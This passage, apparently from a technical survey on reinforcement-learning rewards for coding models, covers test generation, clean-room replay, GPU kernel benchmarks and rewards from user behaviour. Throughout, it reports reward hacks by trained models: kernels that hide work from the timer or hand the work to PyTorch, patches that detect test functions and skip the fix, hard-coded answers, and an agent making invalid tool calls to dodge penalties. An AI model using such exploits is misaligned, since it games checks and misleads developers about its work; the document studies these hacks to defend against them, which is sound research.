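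5. A clustering algorithm groups tests that break the same programs, and the final suite takes some from each group.

The reward for a solution is

- 1.1 if it passes every test,
- −0.1 if it passes none,
- 0.1 × the share of tests passed otherwise.

After training with this method, Qwen3-32B scored 68.4 on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. It scored 65.4 after training with the dataset's original tests and a reward of 1 or 0, and 66.2 with the best competing test generator. Each method had about 40 tests per problem. RobustTests with a reward of 1 or 0 still reached 67.8, so most of the improvement came from the tests. Without the newly written tests the score was 66.9, and without the clustering it was 66.8.

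Zhang and colleagues' validator rejected about 30% of the generated tests, and their manual check found that about 10% of the accepted ones were still invalid. If such faults were independent, only 1.5% of 40-test suites would contain none, and a correct program would almost never pass every test and earn 1.1. Training worked, so the faults probably cluster in certain problems. The partial reward limits the damage in those problems. A correct program that fails four faulty tests out of 40 receives 0.09, and a wrong one that passes half receives 0.05. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so even that small difference can produce a useful advantage if no program in the group passes every test. The partial reward added 1.2 points when the researchers removed the validator, compared with 0.6 when they kept it.

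### Training a second model to write the tests

EvolveCoder and RobustTests both finish their test suites before training begins, so the model is still trained against a fixed set of tests, though a stronger one. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) produces new tests throughout training. It trains two models with opposite aims, one to write programs and the other to write tests that those programs fail.

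For each problem, the code model writes eight solutions. The test model receives the problem and one solution, and writes suites of five tests. The system runs every test input on the reference solution and discards inputs that cause an error or repeat an earlier one. If the test model predicted the wrong output, the system replaces it with the reference solution's output. A store called the Mistake Book keeps the tests that earlier solutions to the same problem failed, until a later solution passes them.

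Let P_new be the share of new tests that a solution passes, P_old the share of tests from the Mistake Book that it passes, and V the share of the test model's tests that were valid as written. Once the Mistake Book has tests for the problem, the rewards are

R_code = ½ (P_old + P_new)

R_test = α · V + (1 − α) · ½ (P_old − P_new + 1)

with α = 0.5. The code reward uses the average of P_new over several suites. Suppose a solution passes 80% of the old tests and 40% of the new ones, and 60% of the new tests were valid. The code model then receives 0.6 and the test model 0.65.

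A single model that wrote both programs and tests could raise its total reward by writing easy tests for itself. Using two models prevents this. The usual precaution with a single model is to hide the program while it writes tests, but then the tests cannot target a particular bug. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a program had to find all sets of three numbers that add up to zero. It passed the dataset's tests, although it mishandled repeated sets. The test model eventually wrote the input [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which exposed the bug.

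The table shows average scores on three programming benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Coder models.

| Model size | Before training | Dataset's own tests | One model writes both | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.2 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 57.0 |
| 3 billion | 60.8 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.2 |
| 7 billion | 68.4 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 70.7 |

Code-A1 beats the dataset's own tests by 0.4 to 1.0 points, which is a small gain given that it requires training a second model. The training problems come from KodCode, where GPT-4o wrote both the solutions and the tests, according to Ruan and colleagues, although Wang and colleagues describe the tests as human-annotated. The comparison is therefore probably weak evidence of how Code-A1 would do against tests that people wrote with care.

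For the smallest model, hiding the program from the test model lowered the score from 57.0 to 55.0, and removing the Mistake Book lowered it to 55.8. In an experiment more relevant to reruns, Wang and colleagues had the finished test model write one suite per problem, then trained a new code model on those fixed suites. The new model scored 56.8, 0.2 points below the full method, so most of the benefit seems to come from better tests rather than from changing them during training. However, these benchmarks measure general programming ability, and the difference might be larger for a model that had learned to exploit a fixed suite.

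### Rewarding an agent for tests that catch errors

A coding agent often writes a test for its own patch, and if it has misunderstood the task, the test may contain the same misunderstanding. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, reward the agent for tests that reject wrong patches. They check this using mutation in its other sense, changing the program instead of the input.

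The agent writes a patch and a test. Fixed rules and a separate language model then make faulty variants of the patch, for example by moving a boundary or reversing a condition. The benchmark's own hidden tests act as the oracle. Variants that pass them drop out, since they may be correct, and the remaining variants join the wrong patches from the other rollouts in a set S. The score for the agent's test is

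VERIF = (number of S caught) / |S| + 0.5 if it catches all of S + h

where h is −0.5 if the test accepts a wrong patch from the agent, −0.25 if it rejects a correct one, and 0 otherwise. A crash does not count as a catch, so the agent gains nothing from a test that simply breaks. The reward for the whole rollout is

R = 3 · CORRECT + VERIF + 0.4 · EDIT + 0.2 · PROCESS

CORRECT is 1 if the patch passes the hidden tests and 0 otherwise. The two small terms reward editing in sensible places and reproducing the bug before fixing it. With these weights, every correct patch gets a higher reward than every wrong one, however good the accompanying test is. The full method also raises the advantage of the assertions that caught variants. Assertions that catch the same variant share the credit, which discourages redundant checks.

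Mohsin and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on 230 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports in Python projects, and tested it on the other 270. In the table, precision is the share of correct patches among those the agent's test accepted.

| Reward (same starting model) | Solved at first attempt | Precision of the agent's tests |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 26.8% |
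| Correct patch only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Plus VERIF | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| Plus credit for each assertion | 43.0% | 41.7% |

The mutation score clearly improves the tests. Its effect on the patches is less certain, because the increase from 39.6% to 40.7% is only three issues out of 270. Removing mutation from the full method lowered the success rate from 43.0% to 38.1%, and counting crashes as catches lowered it to 39.6%.

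These tests would still make a poor reward on their own. The trained agent's tests caught 91% of variants made with familiar rules, but only 74% of wrong patches by other systems. They also rejected 22% of correct patches that differed from the official fix. A version that penalised individual assertions for rejecting correct patches reduced this to 16%. The main method still uses the hidden tests to judge whether a patch is correct, so any gap in them affects the largest term of the reward.

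### How often the tests are wrong

Rajan measured those gaps on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by asking Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. In 11 tasks (22.4%), at least one patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the gold patch. One of these patches checked which function had called it and skipped the fix only when called from the two test functions. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger attacker, succeeded on 57.8% of tasks on average over three runs. The attackers saw part of the gold patch, and without it Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0%.

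These rates count any difference from the gold patch, including some that may be harmless. Counting only inputs that the bug report describes lowers the figure for Sonnet 4 to 8.2%. A passing patch that a model intended to be wrong may also be correct, so intent alone doesn't make it a known wrong solution. The first version of the audit gave 28.6% instead of 22.4% because in three tasks the supposed exploit was effectively the real fix. When Sonnet 5.5 did not see the gold patch, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the real fix.

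Rajan then had Sonnet 4 write new tests to reject the exploits. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result on the gold patch (the official fix), 65 (61.9%) rejected it. A closer look at six of those 65 found ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that stated the opposite of the documented behaviour. If used as rewards, such tests would reject the official fix every time.

Asking another model to review the tests did not solve the problem. The judging model said 92 times that a test would block an exploit, and 61 of those verdicts could be checked by running the code. The judge was right in 31 cases. In 14, the gold patch failed the test, and in 16, both the gold patch and the exploit passed. In the run without a check on the gold patch, the judge reported that 7 of 8 tasks were repaired, but running the code confirmed only one.

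Careful work by people improves tests but doesn't fix every flaw. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing and pruning another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but Rajan later found an exploit in 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

### What to run before a test affects the reward

Both parts of Li and colleagues' definition can be checked by running code, and a model's opinion should not replace either check. A new test should pass through these steps before it contributes to any reward:

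1. Run the validator on the input, and drop the input if the task does not allow it.
2. Confirm that the test really ran on the complete solution. An error or a skipped test counts as a rejection. One of Rajan's own scripts silently left out the parts of a patch that did not apply and ran the tests anyway.
3. Run the reference solution at least twice. It must pass both times, since a result that changes between runs will reject correct programs at random.
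4. Run the wrong solution that the test is meant to catch. It must fail because of a wrong result, and someone must already have confirmed by execution that its behaviour differs from the reference's.
5. Run several other correct solutions, as for any changed condition.

Repository tasks often lack the material for the fifth step. In that case, the designer can limit new tests to behaviour stated in the task description. This limit would have avoided most of the differences in Rajan's 873 patches.

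Checking each new test against both the gold patch and the wrong patch is practical on a larger scale. In the training data of the same coding model, Rajan identified 324 wrong fixes that had passed their tests. For 290 of them, his pipeline produced a test that the gold patch passed and the wrong fix failed. It produced no such test for the other 34, and the designer has to either remove tasks like those or accept the weak check.

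## Rerunning solutions in changed environments

A test with the right expected answer can still pass a broken solution if it runs in the sandbox where the agent worked. The agent may have installed packages, started servers or written temporary files that its program depends on, and a user who receives only the code won't have them. Clean-room replay avoids this by running the submitted solution in a fresh sandbox with nothing left over from the agent's session.

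### Clean-room replay step by step

Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a code repository. The training system has an image, a saved copy of the file system with the bug still in it, and a set of tests that the agent has never seen. A replay then takes six steps:

1. Stop the agent and compare the repository with its starting state. The difference is the patch. It must include new files, which Git's ordinary comparison leaves out until someone adds them.
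2. Start a second sandbox from the original image, not from a copy of the agent's sandbox.
3. Apply the patch, and confirm that all of it went in.
4. Restore the protected files, such as existing tests, test settings and scoring scripts. Delete any new file that the test program would load by itself. For example, the Python test tool pytest runs any `conftest.py` it finds among the tests.
5. Copy in the hidden tests and run them.
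6. Check that every expected test reported a result, since submitted code could end the run early with a success code.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *One to More, More to One*, define a reward of this kind for training software agents at Alibaba. The reward is 1 only if the patch applies, the tests for the requested repair pass, and the tests for existing behaviour still pass. They record invalid patches, timeouts and failed environment builds separately. This matters because a valid solution can be penalized if its replay runs out of time.

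The table shows what a replay does to solutions that passed in the agent's own sandbox.

| Why the solution passed | After replay |
|---|---|
| It reads a file saved outside the repository | Fails |
| It calls a server that the agent left running | Fails |
| It uses a package that the agent installed by hand | Fails, unless the patch declares the package |
| The agent edited a test | Fails, because the original test is back |
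| The code lists the expected outputs | Passes any test that uses the listed inputs |
| The logic is wrong for rare inputs | Passes, unless a hidden test uses one |
| The agent copied the official fix | Passes |

The package row can be unfair to an honest agent. If the task allows new dependencies, the replay has to install the ones the patch declares. The prompt should also state that only files in the repository count as the submission. Otherwise the agent can't know that its installed package will disappear.

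*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Huawei that needs no second sandbox. Each attempt starts in a fresh sandbox, and the tests run there on its final state. The system hides the repository's history while the agent works and restores it if the tests need it. A separate process with higher privileges controls network access, and the grading tools are read-only. These measures make it harder for the agent to look up the official fix, and a replay can't detect whether it did. But a program that depends on a file or server the agent left behind would still pass, so it makes sense to combine these protections with a replay.

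A replay in an unchanged image is also a good baseline for further reruns. If a solution passes there, the designer can change one condition at a time, such as the Python version, the date or the folder. A failure then points to the condition that caused it.

### Faster kernels that were not faster

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor. In a typical training task, the model receives an operation written in PyTorch, a library for neural networks, and has to write a kernel that gives the same output in less time. KernelBench is a benchmark of 250 such tasks.

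Kernels are convenient to rerun because the PyTorch code gives the right output for any new input. The comparison needs a small tolerance, since two correct programs may round numbers differently. The reward also depends on speed, so the designer has to worry about the timer as well as the tests.

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on KernelBench with speed as the reward. In their first version, 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8%) exploited the timer. A GPU can work through several queues of operations at once, but the timer measured only the main queue. The programs moved work to another queue, so the timer stopped before the work was done. The reported speedup was 18×, with no real improvement.

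New inputs would not have exposed this trick, because the outputs were correct and the timer made the same error every time. The fix was to make the timer wait for every queue.

The same training produced three other shortcuts:

- Some programs returned a placeholder that did the calculation only when the correctness check read it, after the clock had stopped. The researchers responded by requiring an ordinary tensor (an array of numbers) with its memory already allocated.
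- Some reduced a setting such as the batch size, which made the job smaller.
- Some stored each output under the memory address of its input and returned the old output when the address came up again.

A rerun can easily catch the last shortcut if the grader writes new values to the same address before each timed run and then checks that run's output. The new values must change the output by more than the tolerance. A few of the stored outputs passed the original check because they happened to be close enough to the right ones.

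Li and colleagues also varied the conditions of measurement. They tested correctness on 1,000 random inputs, after finding that the five used in earlier work were too few. They ran the new kernel and the reference in random order, because whichever ran second benefited from an already warm GPU. They measured each program for 30 minutes. If the speedup was above 3× or more than twice the previous best, they repeated the measurement on another GPU of the same type and accepted it only if the two results differed by less than 10%. This catches random glitches, but it would have missed the trick with the queues, which would have produced a similar false speedup on both GPUs.

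After training, the finished programs were rerun on four other types of GPU. The average speedup was 3.12× on the A100, the type used in training, and between 2.38× and 3.85× on the others. The median fell from 1.42× on the A100 to between 1.18× and 1.34× on the others, so the typical program kept only part of its advantage. These results are good evidence that the gains did not depend on one type of GPU, but they provide little evidence about new tasks, because the model was trained on the same 250 tasks used to measure the speedups.

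### Kernels that leave the work to PyTorch

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) reports another shortcut, in which a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the PyTorch reference or called it from inside its own code. This produced correct output for any input on any machine, without falsifying the timing.

As with other shortcuts, copying earns the largest advantage when every other attempt at the task fails. The researchers therefore switched to a 32-billion-parameter model, which could more often write a real kernel. It still took a partial shortcut by writing kernels for the easy operations and leaving the compute-heavy ones to PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators.

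Similar shortcuts appeared in 2026 with a much stronger model. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, a report by the company Makora, list six kinds of fake kernel. In all of them PyTorch does the real work:

- The program calls the PyTorch operation directly.
- It passes the finished result through a kernel that only copies it.
- It adds zero or multiplies by one in a kernel.
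- It runs a kernel and ignores the output.
- It puts the kernel in a branch that never runs.
- It defines a kernel and never calls it.

Makora uses two checks against these. First, a program follows the references in the code from its entry point and requires at least one kernel to be reachable. This should catch the direct call and the kernel that nothing calls. The other four each contain a reachable kernel. The kernel in the dead branch counts as reachable because the program reads the code without running it. Detecting these four depends on the second check, in which GPT-5 acts as a judge.

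With both checks in place, training raised the share of kernels that were correct on the first attempt from 43.7% to 77.0%. The share that beat PyTorch's compiler rose only from 14.8% to 21.8%. Tehrani and colleagues attribute the smaller gain partly to a reward that weighted correctness more than speed.

A rerun can catch some fake solutions by changing the environment instead of the input. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) run each kernel in an environment that forbids calls to PyTorch's functional operators. A program that relies on them fails, even if its output would have been correct. The change preserves the specification only if the prompt tells the model to write its own kernel.

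The system, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, has several other protections. File permissions stop the agent from editing the scripts that check and time its work. The agent has no web search. The timer warms up the GPU, waits for it to finish and averages repeated runs.

Dai and colleagues also filtered the training tasks. They removed operations with random results, because two correct runs could disagree. They removed tasks whose output hardly depended on the input, because a program that returned a constant would pass them no matter how many new inputs the grader tried. Their correctness check still uses only five random inputs, which is too few to catch rare errors reliably.

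The reward is −1 for a wrong kernel and 1 for a correct one. It rises to 2 if the kernel is more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch, and to 3 if it also beats the compiled version by that margin. A false speedup of 18× therefore gets no higher reward than a real one of 6%, though it still gets a higher reward than a genuine but slow kernel. After training, about 97% of the model's kernels beat the compiled version, compared with 27% before. The whole system produced that improvement, so it is hard to tell how much the protections contributed.

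The table summarises which of these shortcuts a designer could expect to catch with new input values alone.

| Shortcut | Do new input values catch it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Work moved to an unwatched queue | No | A timer that waits for all queues |
| Calculation delayed until the check | No | A completed ordinary tensor before the clock stops |
| Old output returned for a known address | Yes, if they use the same address | Checking the outputs of the timed runs |
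| PyTorch does the work | No | Blocking its operators, or inspecting the code |
| Kernel works for one tensor size only | No | Other sizes |

Whether the change in the last row is fair depends on the task's specification. KernelBench fixes the tensor sizes, so a kernel written for one size is a legitimate answer. Baronio and colleagues note that their speedups hold only for those sizes on the GPUs they used. A designer who wants general kernels should state a range of sizes in the prompt and draw the rerun's sizes from it. The rerun should also measure speed across the range, because a kernel can be correct at every size but fast at only one.

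### Training agents in disturbed environments

A designer can also change the conditions while the agent works, instead of after it has finished. Robotics researchers call this domain randomisation. They train a robot controller under many simulated conditions, such as different textures or amounts of friction, so that real conditions are more likely to fall within the range it was trained on.

*AgentRobustBench* applies the idea to agents that call software tools. It starts from 199 tasks, each with one request and a known correct tool call, and disturbs them in 22 ways. The disturbances fall into four kinds:

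- **Observation:** the request contains typing errors, or the request or tool description uses different wording.
- **Action:** a wrong tool appears beside the right one, often with the same name.
- **Reward:** names or descriptions give a misleading impression of a tool's cost or speed.
- **Transition:** the first tool call returns an error, such as a timeout, and the agent has to try again.

The experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model. It followed ToolRL, an existing training recipe, but replaced the roughly 4,000 clean training tasks with tasks that had the first three kinds of disturbance. The researchers left out tool errors to see whether the benefits would carry over to them. The baseline was the public ToolRL model, trained from the same starting model on clean tasks.

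| | Clean training | Disturbed training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on undisturbed tasks | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Accuracy on all disturbed tasks | 40.4% | 46.3% |
| Points lost to observation disturbances | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Points lost to action disturbances | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Points lost to reward disturbances | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Points lost to transition disturbances | 31.5 | 23.1 |

The model improved on tool errors even though it never encountered them in training. Failures in these tasks fell from 808 to 702 out of 1,194. The model gave up without another tool call in about 240 cases, down from 380, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. It had apparently become more persistent, and some of the extra attempts succeeded.

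Training helps more when it includes the kind of disturbance used in testing. On tasks with misleading tool information, the model trained without disturbances scored 18.8%. A model trained only on observation and action disturbances scored 23.0%, and one trained on the same amount of data that also included misleading tool information scored 30.3%. Training on the other disturbances alone therefore produced roughly a third of the gain.

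These results show that the agent picks the right tool more often and retries more often after an error. Each task's answer is a single tool call, so there is no program to rerun on another machine.

### Training with wrong test results

In *Bridging Online and Offline RL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered the test results that a model sees while writing code. In their tasks, the model writes a program, sees one public test that the program failed, and revises the program. Hidden tests check whether the program is correct.

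Their training method, Cobalt, first collects sequences of such attempts from a reference model and cuts them off after each test result. During reinforcement learning, the model only has to write the next program. Since the earlier attempts already exist, the researchers can change the test result without generating them again.

To create wrong results, they swapped the expected outputs of two public tests whose outputs differed. If one input should give 3 and another 8, the altered tests require 8 and 3, so no correct program can pass either. They evaluated the models on 184 tasks altered this way, with up to eight revisions per program.

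After ordinary Cobalt training, the share of Qwen3 8B's programs that were correct fell from 47.0% at the first attempt to 41.4% after revisions. When the researchers added about 6,900 examples with wrong test results to the original 13,100, the share rose from 47.7% at the first attempt to 50.5% after revisions.

The researchers also counted the revisions in which a program changed to satisfy a wrong test while still passing all the correct public ones. GPT-5 sorted these revisions into types, and its labels matched the researchers' on 47 of 50 examples.

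| Model | Starting model | After Cobalt | After Cobalt with wrong results added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, all such revisions | 229 | 855 | 85 |
| Qwen3 8B, hard-coded answers | 73 | 435 | 15 |
| R1-Distill 8B, all such revisions | 61 | 196 | 119 |
| R1-Distill 8B, hard-coded answers | 9 | 40 | 23 |

Ordinary training taught both models to follow test results too readily, and the added examples reduced this greatly for Qwen3 and moderately for R1-Distill. The counts overstate the number of separate problems because a model can change the same program back and forth many times. The added examples also made the training set about 50% larger, so some of the improvement in accuracy could come from the extra data. The extra data is less likely to explain the drop from 435 hard-coded answers to 15.

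A model could do well in this training by ignoring test results in general, which would be harmful when the tests are right. There is little sign that this happened. On ordinary problems from the same source, both models improved with the added examples. On a separate benchmark, R1-Distill improved and Qwen3 became slightly worse.

Cobalt is better evidence about finished programs than the tool-use experiment, because hidden tests grade the code and the researchers checked it for listed answers. However, the conditions did not change for the finished program, which still faced one fixed set of hidden tests in one environment. The altered tests in the evaluation were also of the same kind as those in training, so the result may not carry over to subtler errors, such as an expected answer that is off by one.

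The experiment also points to a risk in showing an agent the results of reruns while it works. If the expected answer for a changed condition is wrong, the agent may break a correct program to match it.

### Telling a brittle solution from a flaky environment

A rerun can fail even when the solution isn't at fault. A download may fail, a shared machine may run out of memory, or a test may depend on the order in which two processes finish. An environment is flaky if it sometimes gives different verdicts on the same solution for such reasons.

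As with any new condition, the safeguard is to run the reference solution under it and discard the condition if the reference fails. When Zhao and colleagues build their tasks, they repeatedly run the official fix to remove tests that are flaky or that stop working as time passes, for example because they compare a date with a fixed year. *LEGO-RL* removes a common cause of such failures by storing everything the tests need in the task's image, so that nothing depends on an outside server.

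A few checks before training will miss a rare fault, just as a few inputs miss a rare error in a program. If the environment breaks 5% of runs at random, finding the fault with 95% probability takes 59 runs. It is therefore useful to run the reference again whenever a solution fails during training:

- If the reference also fails, discard the condition for every rollout of that task.
- If the reference passes, run the solution again. A second failure makes it likely that the solution is brittle.
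- If the solution passes the second time, run both several more times and compare how often they fail.

Comparing the solution's failure rate with the reference's takes more runs than one might expect. Suppose the solution fails five times in 20 runs and the reference never fails in 20. If both had the same failure rate, all five failures would come from the solution only about 2% of the time. With two failures instead of five, that would happen about a quarter of the time, too often to blame the solution.

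The reward should depend on all of the solution's runs, not just the best one. A program that fails half the time will pass at least one of two runs 75% of the time, so accepting any pass would reward the unreliable programs that rerunning is meant to catch.

CUDA-L1 applies the same principle to timing. Every round measures the reference alongside the new kernel, so anything that slows down the whole GPU affects both. CUDA-L1 also discards a measurement if its average varies too much between parts of the measuring period.

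Crashes need the same comparison with the reference solution. *LEGO-RL* gives an attempt no weight in training if the infrastructure failed, but keeps attempts that the agent didn't finish. When a sandbox runs out of memory, the cause may be the machine or a program that uses far too much. If the reference solution runs with memory to spare in an identical sandbox, the program is the more likely cause.

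The reference solution can also be brittle. If the task promises support for Python 3.13 and the reference fails there, the designer should repair the reference and keep the condition, because real users depend on that support. Time and memory limits should leave a margin, since another correct solution may need slightly more than the reference.

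## Rewarding what happens to the work later

A rerun takes place within minutes of the agent finishing, but some faults appear only when people use the code or try to change it. A reward can wait for these later events. Three of them are fairly easy to record:

| Later event | How to score it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps or removes the edit | Share of the changed code still there after a fixed time | The user drops the feature, or nobody notices a bug |
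| Someone changes the same code again | Whether the new change passes its tests | The new task was unusually hard |
| The user replies | A language model judges whether the user is satisfied | The user changes their mind, or gives up without complaining |

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, tracks the first and third. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, define a "Keep Rate" as the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. They also have a language model read the user's replies for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error trace. They use both measures to compare versions of the software around the model. According to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed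 it Grok Build in November.

Users' replies contain enough information to train on. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team had a language model label 535,737 exchanges between a coding assistant and senior engineers at their company. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of user messages were negative, 3.5% positive and 76.6% neutral. The neutral share is high because satisfied users mostly ask for the next thing. The labels also record whether a complaint was fair, since users sometimes reject work that followed their instructions.

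The team then trained a model to make approved responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. The model solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% after ordinary training on the same conversations. The replies helped, but the benchmark does not measure whether the code lasts longer.

### Delay, attribution and the need for users

The usual training algorithms need attempts by the current version of the model, so a reward that arrives after an update applies to an outdated version. If a company updates its model every five hours and waits 30 days to see whether an edit survives, the result applies to a model that has since been updated 144 times. A shorter wait avoids this but misses faults that take longer to appear, such as one that breaks a program at the end of the month.

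It is also hard to tell which action caused the outcome. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes an agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error, and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The mistake hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a short hint where the mistake happened, such as a list of the available tools, and measures how it changes the model's probabilities for the next words. Training then moves the model, when it doesn't have the hint, towards those probabilities for that turn only. This requires locating the mistake, which is much harder when the only evidence is that a user deleted the code three weeks later.

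*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses each user reply to judge what the agent did since the previous one, and combines this with a check of the final result. With simulated users, this method raised the average score across nine kinds of task, although scores on some kinds fell. The work between two replies can still include both good and bad steps. When the Qwen Team left all rejected responses out of ordinary training, the average score on three benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2%.

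The third difficulty is that a new model has no users, so its developers must first train it with another reward. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trains its agent in simulated coding sessions. The computer in such a session is easier to simulate than the user. Deployment provides real users, but a user normally sees only one response to a request, so there is no group of attempts for GRPO to compare.

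Users can also be wrong about the work. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which covers small models that learn from users' reactions, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. It also advises ignoring unclear reactions and mixing in verified outcomes. This matters for brittle code because a user can see that today's totals look right but may not notice that the program lists them instead of calculating them.

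### Training Composer on its users

Cursor first trained on user behaviour with Tab, a model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrates the reward with a simple version: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

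0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Tab largely avoids the three difficulties. Users accept or reject a suggestion almost at once, each decision concerns one suggestion, and the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer work with less immediate feedback. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post from March 2026, describe this cycle:

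1. Cursor deploys the current version and records how users respond to it.
2. The system converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. The new version takes Cursor's internal tests, including a benchmark drawn from its engineers' own coding sessions.
5. If there is no significant decline, Cursor deploys the new version.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version of the model being trained. The rewards are noisy, and the model needs large batches to improve.

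In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions, the agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Responses were also 10.3% faster, which may account for some of the drop in complaints. If the percentages are relative and users previously kept 80% of edits, they would now keep about 82%. The company reported these figures without sample sizes or margins of error. Jackson and colleagues don't give the reward formula or explain how long an edit must last to count as persisting.

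The results are encouraging but provide little evidence about faults that take weeks to appear. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because the user will judge a complete result.

### Two ways Composer avoided bad rewards

At first, Cursor discarded every training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Training made ordinary failures less likely but did not penalize invalid calls, so invalid calls became relatively more likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and treating them as negative.

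A rerun reward that excludes every attempt whose sandbox crashed has the same weakness, which is another reason to compare crashes with the reference solution.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but the incentive to ask never reversed, so without a change the share of responses containing edits would have kept falling sharply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and adjusted the reward function until the editing rate stabilised. Jackson and colleagues do not publish the new formula.

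Jain's simple reward shows how this can happen. An edit with a 20% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.05, while doing nothing earns 0. Doing nothing is the right choice for Tab, because the user has not asked for a suggestion. But Composer's users have asked for a change, so an unnecessary question should lower the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation, and that each exploit works like a bug report. The argument is only partly convincing, because both exploits worked despite the real users, through a fault in how Cursor turned the users' behaviour into rewards. Keeping an edit is also an imperfect sign of quality, since a special-cased program can stay in a codebase until someone notices the special-casing.

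### How agents fare when they build on agent code

Developers can also create the later event themselves, without waiting for users. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, present CodeThread, which turns a benchmark task into two consecutive tasks:

1. Start with a repository that has an open issue, such as a bug to fix. Empty the bodies of the target functions but keep their names and parameters.
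2. Have a language model describe what is missing and an agent write the functions again.
3. Keep the agent's version only if it passes the tests for existing behaviour and still fails the tests for the open issue.
4. Ask the agent to resolve the issue twice, once starting from the agent-written code and once from the original human code.
5. Run the benchmark's tests on both results.

The third step ensures that both starting points do equally well on the existing tests. It also helps to rule out a simpler explanation, that an earlier change left test failures behind. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) distinguishes such failures from code that is hard to build on, and CodeThread excludes starting points with known failures.

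Patel and colleagues drew 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks and tested four models. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of tasks resolved when an agent built on code written by agents instead of humans.

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
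| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The share fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The largest drop was for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, from 45.2% to 32.0%. These figures cover only the tasks for which all four models produced a usable starting point. On all 397 tasks that GLM 4.7 qualified for, the drop was 11.1 points. The FeatBench row covers 16 tasks, so its 12.5-point drop amounts to two tasks. Across the benchmarks, the average drop was 8.2 points for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, and 4.1 for bug fixes.

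To look for causes, Patel and colleagues examined cases in which the agent succeeded from only one of the two starting points. There were 454 of these, and in 64% the successful attempt started from human code. Standard measures of the first version's complexity and length did not predict which attempt would succeed. Three other features did:

- **Input checks and error handling:** If the agent's first version changed these, the odds that only the attempt from human code succeeded were 1.83 times as high. For example, an agent's function might return an empty value where the original raised an error.
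- **Size of the second change:** The odds also rose when the attempt from agent code added more lines than the one from human code (odds ratio 1.88).
- **Difficulty:** Easier tasks were more likely to succeed only from human code (odds ratio 1.42).

Together these features explain little of the variation. A language model then examined 262 failures where the agent's first version differed meaningfully from the human one and traced only 54 (21%) to that difference, so most of the gap has no known cause.

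Some of the changes in error handling would be easier to catch with an ordinary rerun. The designer could run the agent's function and the original on invalid inputs and compare the errors. This comparison is fair only if the task description states which errors the function should raise.

### Turning follow-up tasks into a reward

CodeThread is a measurement, not a training reward. Patel and colleagues tested finished models and did not train any on the results.

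A designer could turn it into a reward by choosing m follow-up tasks for each training task, perhaps from later changes in the project's history. A separate agent with frozen weights would attempt them on each solution y that passes the ordinary tests, and on a reference solution:

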